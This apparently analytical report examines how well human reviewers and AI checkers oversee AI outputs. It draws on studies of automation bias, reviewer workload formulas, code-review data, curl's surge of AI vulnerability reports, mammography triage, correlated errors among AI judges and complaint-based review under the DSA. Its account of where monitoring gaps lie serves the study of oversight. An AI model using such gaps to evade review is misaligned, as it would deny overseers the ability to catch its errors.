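Reviewing text can work well when the error contradicts something the reviewer knows. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a system that drafts the notes patients take home from an emergency department. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited the draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One case is too few to establish a catch rate, but a doctor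 should find this sort of error easily.

The same audit found six omissions, which are harder to spot. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, explains that nothing on the page prompts a reviewer to notice what is missing. Some omissions may not matter much, since doctors writing by hand in the emergency department study left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a study in which researchers put errors such as omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right into a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The fastest human reader took about 25 seconds per report. Doctors probably catch fewer errors in everyday review, because those in the study were looking for errors in a set that contained many.

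*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with comments from a language model. The comments led them to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. The comments seem to have drawn their attention to the problems the model had flagged.

Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code may not help much either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of software practitioners as they reviewed Python code containing planted faults. People had written all of the original code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. The label led reviewers to spend more time on the code, but with the same scrutiny.

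### Which remedies earn their time

Deployers promise explanations of AI outputs more often than other safeguards, but the evidence that explanations help is the weakest. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining an AI's output made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen openly marked applicants down for being women, and the bias still affected decisions.

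Explanations can even make errors more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had been right when CORA was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of CORA's citations seemed to support its advice, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the most plausible wrong answers may have come with the most plausible sources. Citations also helped doctors accept correct advice. But a reviewer who checks only whether a source looks relevant may do worse than one who has no source.

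Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer should help, because they then have an opinion to defend, but the evidence for this is thin. Chanda and colleagues had every doctor judge first, so their study can't show whether doing so reduced deference. Even then, doctors deferred to CORA in about a third of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

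A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's output does the whole job, so the deployer saves little or no labour. But the deployer gets a record of what the reviewer would have decided alone, and can count both the errors the reviewer corrected after seeing the output and the right answers the reviewer abandoned. A bank might ask for this on one file in twenty.

Training alone doesn't seem to be enough for reviewers to catch errors reliably. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no comparison group without this training, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners, so knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about AI.

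Lawyers would expect accountability to reduce missed errors, but few studies have tested this directly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses when targets were rare. Money may help more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect rare ones quickly and accurately, although rarity still influenced them more than the reward did. A bank that paid a bonus for each error found would have to watch for employees who reversed correct decisions to earn it.

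There is better evidence for planting errors for reviewers to find. Airports in many countries already use software that adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten displays in the main task contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays to every 250 in the main task and gave feedback on the test displays, the students found more of the Ts in the main task, with no significant rise in false alarms. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T, in addition to the time they spent on the test displays.

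The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the planted ones. A bank can plant files in which the system has counted a closed account as a debt, but it can't plant kinds of errors nobody has thought of. Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried in an earlier series, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

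Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right made them more likely to miss rare targets. When almost every message confirms that there was nothing to find, people stop expecting to find anything. A bank would do better to give its employees feedback on the planted files than to tell them each time they approve a file correctly.

The most promising result for language models comes from attaching warnings to individual outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language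 models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

A traffic light takes a second to read and lets reviewers spend their time on the cases that need it. But other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural errors that they would all make. A green light beside a shared error could make the doctor less careful than having no light.

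Becker and colleagues list a forced delay before responding among the measures that failed to eliminate the rare-target effect. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help either. A deployer that gives its reviewers more time therefore still has to give them a reason to doubt the output.

### Does a weak check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green concluded from the research then available that people are mostly unable to protect the public from algorithms' errors, biases and inflexibility. He argued that laws that rely on this oversight create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. He said these laws also make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm.

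Green proposed that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the agency's case. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommended allowing human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case.

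Imperfect review still catches some harmful errors. *For the record* reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that oversight often fails, but it also points out that child welfare experts in the UK corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

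Which side is right depends partly on what the agency would have done without a reviewer. Suppose a council's tool wrongly flags 100 of every 1,000 families for investigation, and caseworkers catch 40 of those errors. If the council would have used the tool even without review, the review spares 40 families from investigation. But suppose the council bought the tool only because caseworkers would check its results, and caseworkers working without the tool would have wrongly flagged 50 families. Then 60 families are wrongly flagged even after review, ten more than if the council had not bought the tool.

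To settle the argument for this council, someone would have to count the errors made by the tool alone, by caseworkers alone and by the two together, at realistic caseloads. An experiment could supply those counts, but it couldn't show whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without such rules, including the systems they rejected.

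The reply does little to weaken Green's proposal, because an agency whose reviewers catch 40% of errors could present that figure and let the public judge whether it is good enough. The main difficulty is cost. A small council can't afford a trial for every product it buys, so it would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and results from one setting don't reliably hold in another. A trial in which doctors had twelve minutes per case is weak evidence of how doctors perform with twelve seconds, and an agency that doubled its reviewers' caseload would need to test them again.

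## What happens when output grows faster than review

Whether a reviewer gets twelve minutes per case or twelve seconds is mostly a matter of arithmetic. A deployer needs to know how many outputs arrive each day, how long a proper review takes, how many reviewers it has and how many minutes each can spend reviewing. Dividing the work by the time available gives the load:

load = (outputs per day × minutes per review) ÷ (reviewers × review minutes per reviewer per day)

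Below 1, the reviewers can keep up on average. Above 1, the backlog grows every day until something changes.

### 10,000 outputs and 20 reviewers

Suppose a firm's system produces 10,000 outputs a day, a proper review takes six minutes, and each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for reviewing. Reviewing every output properly would take 60,000 minutes a day, which requires 167 reviewers. The firm has 20, who can supply 7,200 minutes, so its load (review time needed divided by time available) is 8.3. They can review 1,200 outputs (12%) properly or look at all 10,000 for about 43 seconds each.

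If the firm holds every output until someone has reviewed it properly, the backlog grows by 8,800 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 176,000, and a new output will wait about seven months for review.

Hiring 167 people wouldn't be enough in practice. They could review 10,020 outputs a day, only 20 more than the usual 10,000. If 11,000 arrived one Monday, 980 would be left unreviewed, and clearing them would take 49 working days. With 180 reviewers, only 200 would be left, and the firm would clear them the next day.

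Delays also rise sharply before the load reaches 1. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and files arriving at random, the average wait is the review time × load ÷ (1 − load). With six-minute reviews, that is 24 minutes at a load of 0.8, 54 minutes at 0.9 and almost ten hours at 0.99. Waits build up because the reviewer can't use idle minutes from a quiet hour to review files that arrive together later. A large team smooths out such bunches, but it still needs spare capacity for a busy day.

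| Response | What the firm with 20 reviewers would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Hire at least 147 more reviewers | Wages |
| Less time | Give each output 43 seconds | Missed errors in outputs marked as approved |
| Fewer outputs | Cut production to 1,200 a day | Lost business or slower service |
| Selective review | Review 1,200 properly and release 8,800 unread | Errors among the unread outputs |
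| No review | Release everything | Every error gets through |

Giving every output less time can catch more errors than fully reviewing a sample. If a six-minute review catches 60% of errors, reviewing a random 12% of outputs catches about 7% of all errors. Spending 43 seconds on every output takes about the same total time and does better if it catches more than 7%, which it may well do when outputs are short and simple. But it also leaves 10,000 approvals on file that look like proper reviews.

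Managers are likely to cut the time spent on each review even when that is the worse option. Hiring takes months and needs a budget, and cutting output means turning away work. A backlog is visible on a dashboard and may breach a legal deadline, like those for insurers' decisions, while shorter reviews are easy to overlook. Reviewers with a daily target will often shorten their reviews without being told to.

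### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software developers met this problem earlier than most professions, and they keep unusually good records. They usually propose changes to a program through pull requests, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the changes are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers at an unnamed software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

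The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The company also put no limit on AI spending, which makes it a favourable case.

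The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. By these percentages, the number with a comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

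The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer changes would normally draw more comments. Some of those approvals may still have followed a careful review, since a good change may need no comment.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI's work than with other work. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those marked as AI-authored received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

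The delays followed the pattern the load formula predicts. During 2025, the time from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merging rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That figure fell in early 2026, but only because more code was skipping human comment. For pull requests that did get comments, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. According to He and colleagues, the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

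The target may have made this easier to overlook because it counted merged pull requests. An approval without comment added as much to the count as a careful review, and did so sooner. The researchers recommend that companies with output targets also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly they review it.

### What a stable reversion rate can hide

When a merged change breaks something, a developer can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, even though people were examining less of the code. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if reviewers had been catching a lot of broken code, some of it should have shown up within months.

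Even if the failure rate stays the same, users of the software can experience more failures as output grows. If developers have to revert 2% of 10,000 changes, 200 bad ones got through. At 31,000 changes, the same rate means 620.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. Reviewers used to catch 25 of them, and the staff noticed and reverted 20 of the 25 that got through. Now reviewers catch only 10. Because fewer people know the code well, the staff notice just 20 of the 40 that get through. The company reverts 20 changes in both cases, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 5 to 20. Security flaws can easily go unnoticed for years.

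Developers can also repair a bad change instead of reverting it, and AI makes repairs easier. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers' bug-fix pull requests had risen to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, which is mildly reassuring. None of these measures would show whether the code is becoming harder to understand and maintain.

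### More code, few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined AI's effect on both the code developers write and the software they release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases.

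Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that human effort still limits output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means that each is of little use without the other. In a textbook production function with that elasticity and equal weight on both inputs, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

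Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and releasing it. People also decide what to build and whether it is ready, and the study doesn't show which step causes the most delay. Releases may also have grown. If all the extra commits were released, each release would contain more than twice as many commits as before, and its reviewers would have more to read.

The two studies are consistent if human review stopped limiting output at the company but still limited it elsewhere. At the company, code could be merged with less human review, so merged pull requests doubled. Across GitHub, the extra code mostly did not lead to extra releases.

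Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. So a company that cuts output to what its reviewers can handle may lose less than its managers fear, since some of the extra output was apparently of little use to anyone.

### Amazon adds "controlled friction"

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly tightened human approval for changes to its most important retail systems. Its shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

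Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. It told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers don't need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

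Yet internal documents described in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* set out a temporary programme to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Both accounts can be true if the rules covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it.

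It would be sensible to base the rule on which system a change affects, because everyone can see that, while an engineer can hide or forget AI's part in the change. If one review was normal before, a second doubles the reviewing time for each change, so the company would need to limit the rule to systems where a failure would do serious damage. A second reviewer wouldn't necessarily have prevented the wiki incident, though, because a colleague who trusted the same wiki might have agreed.

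### Good reports that take longer to handle

Amazon can tell its engineers to submit less, but Daniel Stenberg has no such control over the strangers who send reports to curl, the open-source project he leads. Curl transfers data over the internet and has perhaps thirty billion installations, on devices from phones to cars. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a small group of maintainers has to assess each report.

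At first, the problem was false reports, some of which described functions that did not exist. According to LWN, Stenberg tried requiring people to disclose their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts. In January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

In spring the false reports almost disappeared. Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the workload grew, because maintainers can reject an invented flaw quickly but have to investigate a plausible one. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, four or five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). In October it got about ten a day for a time (Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Each report takes hours to days to process, according to his slides for a talk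 that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). At four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full-time.

The project has tried several ways to reduce the load. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports during July, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he reports that the maintainers rested and worked through other people's queued pull requests. He had been told that industry rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but he took the risk. Nothing urgent came up, although he noted that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The pause postponed work rather than removing it, so its main benefit was to the maintainers' health.

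In October the project limited each contributor to two open pull requests, because AI-assisted submissions had risen steeply and some contributors didn't seem to understand their own changes. The limit applies whether or not they use AI, so nobody has to prove how they wrote the code. Contributors who reach the limit also have to wait for reviewers before submitting more.

From 26 October, the project also made all reports of low or medium severity public, which lets volunteers help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. He sees no way to avoid that because maintainers are at "the brink of what we can muster".

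On 5 November, the curl project received 45 reports in a single email after signing up for a free scanning service from Anthropic (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and Stenberg writes that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Most of the reports were useful, but someone who knew the program still had to identify the one with dangerous advice.

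Academic peer review has a similar problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. The effort of writing a paper or a security report used to limit the number of submissions, and reviewers depended on that limit more than they realised.

### The case for reading less

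If AI keeps improving, the best response may be to stop having people read most code. An automated test takes seconds and checks every change in the same way. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster*, argues that developers should submit changes with evidence that they work, such as test results, and keep human review for questions of risk, intent and accountability. A reviewer who doesn't have to look for typing errors has more time to consider whether the change is a good idea.

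Curl's experience supports part of this argument. Better tools ended the flood of false reports after declarations and bans had failed. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that AI-assisted reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be hard for reporters to produce. Anthropic also found a high-severity vulnerability in curl in 2026, according to *Daniel's week* (14 November 2026). People had been examining the code for decades, so more human reading might never have found it.

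At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts did not noticeably increase when the share of code that people commented on fell sharply. This may be because much of the earlier human review had caught little, or because the AI reviewers replaced it adequately.

Automating one check can also move the queue to the next one. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that its own developers who used an AI review tool shipped about twice as many pull requests, and that reviewers requested 39% fewer changes. But their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, against 5.5 hours for colleagues without the tool. The company thinks this is because people had more pull requests to attend to. If so, better code alone won't shorten the wait while a person still has to approve every change.

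A more basic limit is that tests check only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose a shop wants a discount to apply after tax, but an AI writes both the code and the test assuming it applies before tax. The test will pass. If someone who knows what the shop wanted reviews the code, they could spot the mistake in a few seconds.

The argument for reading less is also much stronger for software than for decisions about people. Developers can run a program before they release it, and if it fails they can usually restore the previous version within minutes. A bank has no comparable test for a loan refusal, because it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

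## Ways to oversee output without reading all of it

A bank that can't test its loan refusals automatically can still choose which ones employees read, have software check the rest, and make mistakes easier to undo. Some of these methods catch individual errors, while others only measure how many there are. Measuring errors may satisfy a law that regulates the system, but not one that protects the person refused a loan.

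### Reading the riskiest outputs

The firm with 10,000 outputs a day and 20 reviewers can review 1,200 of them (12%) properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. If the firm picks its 1,200 at random, the reviewers see 24 errors and catch about 14, or 7% of the 200. Suppose instead that a program scores every output for risk, and the riskiest 1,200 contain 70% of the errors. The reviewers then see 140 errors and catch 84, or 42% of the 200.

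Selection also means that reviewers see errors more often. About one in nine of the files they review is wrong, instead of one in fifty, so they may stay more alert.

The program can rank outputs by how much harm an error would do as well as by how likely an error is. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says that the company's AI picks posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. A bank might similarly review a mortgage refusal with a 1% chance of error before a refused €500 overdraft with a 10% chance.

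Breast screening shows how well a good selector can work. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to 13,896 past mammograms, including 1,254 from women with cancer. The system gave its top risk score to 80% of the cancers but only about 9% of the other examinations. It also gave its lowest score to 26 cancers. Radiologists had not found 23 of them at screening either, and these 23 came to light later. Some of those tumours may not have been visible on the image, but the overlap suggests that a selector can give its lowest risk scores to the same cases that people find hard.

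The bank's selector could fail in the same way. If the bank's system counts a closed account as a debt, the file looks complete and the refusal looks obvious, so a selector that relies on the system's confidence won't choose the file for review. A selector can also drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British sites, the live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the risk threshold needed recalibrating.

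A firm that reads only the outputs its selector picks will never find out about these failures, so it should also review some that the selector does not pick. In the invented example, the 8,800 unread outputs contain 60 errors. A random sample of 100 of those outputs each day would contain about 14 errors a month, enough to show what kinds of error the selector misses.

Choosing which outputs to review by their risk can be part of effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. It can't satisfy a rule that requires a person to review every output of a certain kind, such as every insurance denial on medical grounds. The bank also couldn't claim that an employee was involved in the refusals nobody opened, so it would owe those applicants the safeguards for automated decisions.

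### What 300 clean samples prove

Random sampling is a good way to estimate the error rate, though it is a poor way to catch individual errors. Suppose a firm checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a close approximation of this upper limit.

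The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the firm can conclude from the same clean sample only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. The firm should therefore assign the sample to its best reviewers and give them plenty of time. The outputs must also be independent. If 300 refusals all come from one afternoon and were affected by the same faulty data feed, the firm can learn little from them about the rest of the month.

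An average can hide a group that the system treats badly. If 5% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 files is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The bank would need a separate, larger sample of self-employed applicants. Meta publishes the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall figure covers more kinds of action, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for individual languages, but it is a poor guide to how often Meta reverses automated actions on posts in Maltese.

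Even a very accurate system gets many people's cases wrong when it makes millions of decisions. TikTok reported that later checks found 97.6% of its automated removals in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Global Dating Insights. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. If accuracy stayed the same, more than two million of those automated removals were wrong.

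If the firm samples 300 of its 10,000 outputs, a person with a wrong decision has a 3% chance of being in the sample. The firm may fix the system because of what it finds, which helps future applicants but not the other 97% of people already wronged. Sampling therefore suits duties that concern the whole system. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, which they can't calculate without re-examining some decisions.

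### One radiologist or two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

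| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancer-free women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They are the best test of the method because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The higher detection rate at screening was statistically significant.

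Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that those results covered the first 80,033 women.

Even with 44% fewer readings, the AI group needed roughly 112 for every 100 women, compared with 200 under double reading. At least one radiologist still read every woman's images, and about one woman in eight had two readings. The trial provides good evidence for saving the second reading but no direct evidence for dropping the first. It also tested triage and decision support together, so their effects can't be separated, and a bank that copied only the triage might get a worse result.

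This method can satisfy a law that requires only one person to review each case, but not the AI Act's requirement of a second check for remote biometric identification. Its main weakness is that the lone reader of an image knows the software has rated it low-risk. A different Swedish study avoided this by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. The AI acted as an independent third reader, and images above a set risk score went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged them. This design keeps the radiologists' judgements separate from the AI's but doesn't reduce the number of images they have to read.

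### When the checker is another model

A second AI model can read every output for a few cents. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

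The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the smallest model at low effort accepted 78%. False alarms were less common, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes. These were hard cases, because the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. The strict standard may also have been unfair, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the test checked. A review by the largest model cost about nine cents on average, so it is a cheap extra check that catches some of what the tests missed, though it would be a mistake to let it replace the other reviews.

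Other checkers make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewed hardware designs. They rarely accepted a faulty one, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed no faults and rejected 13% of correct designs. A checker with the same error rates would flag all 200 errors in the firm's 10,000 outputs, along with 1,274 correct outputs. Together, these are more than the firm's 20 reviewers could examine in a day.

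A checker can also miss nearly everything a person would notice. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), AI reviewers caught under 4% of the flaws that human reviewers had pointed out in instruction files for coding agents. Results are better for narrow tasks. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method for filtering false alarms out of automated bug reports was 93% to 94% accurate on a company's data. It could replace at least one round of manual review, but it missed too many real bugs to replace manual review entirely.

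Two checkers help less than their separate error rates suggest, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both accept something false:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false items that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each checker accepts 10% of the firm's 200 errors a day. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% of the errors, or two a day, would get past both. In one of the paper's tests, based on the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. About eight errors a day would then get past two models from the same family, and about seven would get past two from different families. A second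 checker is still worth having, since one alone would let through 20, but choosing it from another company catches only about one or two more errors a day. In the paper's own data, mixing families made little consistent difference to how often both models were wrong.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. The panel beat its best member on only one dataset, by a negligible 0.2 points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges for shopping data was worth about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed every individual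 member.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper judge, so passing cases up to them gained little.

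A deployer can expose some shared errors without human labels. It can ask two models whether an applicant's income exceeds her debts, and separately whether it doesn't. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But the check misses a shared error when each model's wrong answers are consistent with each other, and training a model to be consistent makes this more likely.

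An AI checker can't by itself meet any duty of human review, but it can help a reviewer decide what to read first where the law allows. Colorado's bar on AI assistance may forbid even that when someone has requested the review.

### Waiting for someone to complain

Online platforms make more moderation decisions than anyone could read. In the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, platforms recorded 3.71 billion decisions in the EU over 180 days, 42% of them fully automated. Reviewing each automated decision for one minute would take 26 million hours.

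The DSA therefore relies heavily on reviewing decisions when users complain. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and let them complain. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

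How much staff must do is unclear. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the Digital Services Act's wording may let them supervise the complaints system without examining every complaint. The word "supervision" does suggest that, but if software decides a complaint and no employee sees it, the decision seems to rest solely on automated means, which the Act prohibits. A question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission how it enforces this ban.

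Users have contested 165 million content moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* combines the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds a reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN.

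Those corrections depend on a user who notices the decision, thinks it is wrong and bothers to object. Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how unevenly that happens:

| Reason for removing a post | Removals | Complaints | Posts restored after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 |

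Complaints and random sampling work much better together than either does alone. Facebook users contested about 21% of removals for hateful conduct and won 12% of the time. They contested fewer than 3% of cybersecurity removals but won 94% of the time. These ratios are approximate because some complaints and restorations relate to earlier periods. Most of the uncontested cybersecurity removals may have been scam links whose owners saw no point in complaining, or many may have been harmless posts by ordinary users who didn't bother to complain. Facebook could find out by re-examining a random sample of uncontested removals.

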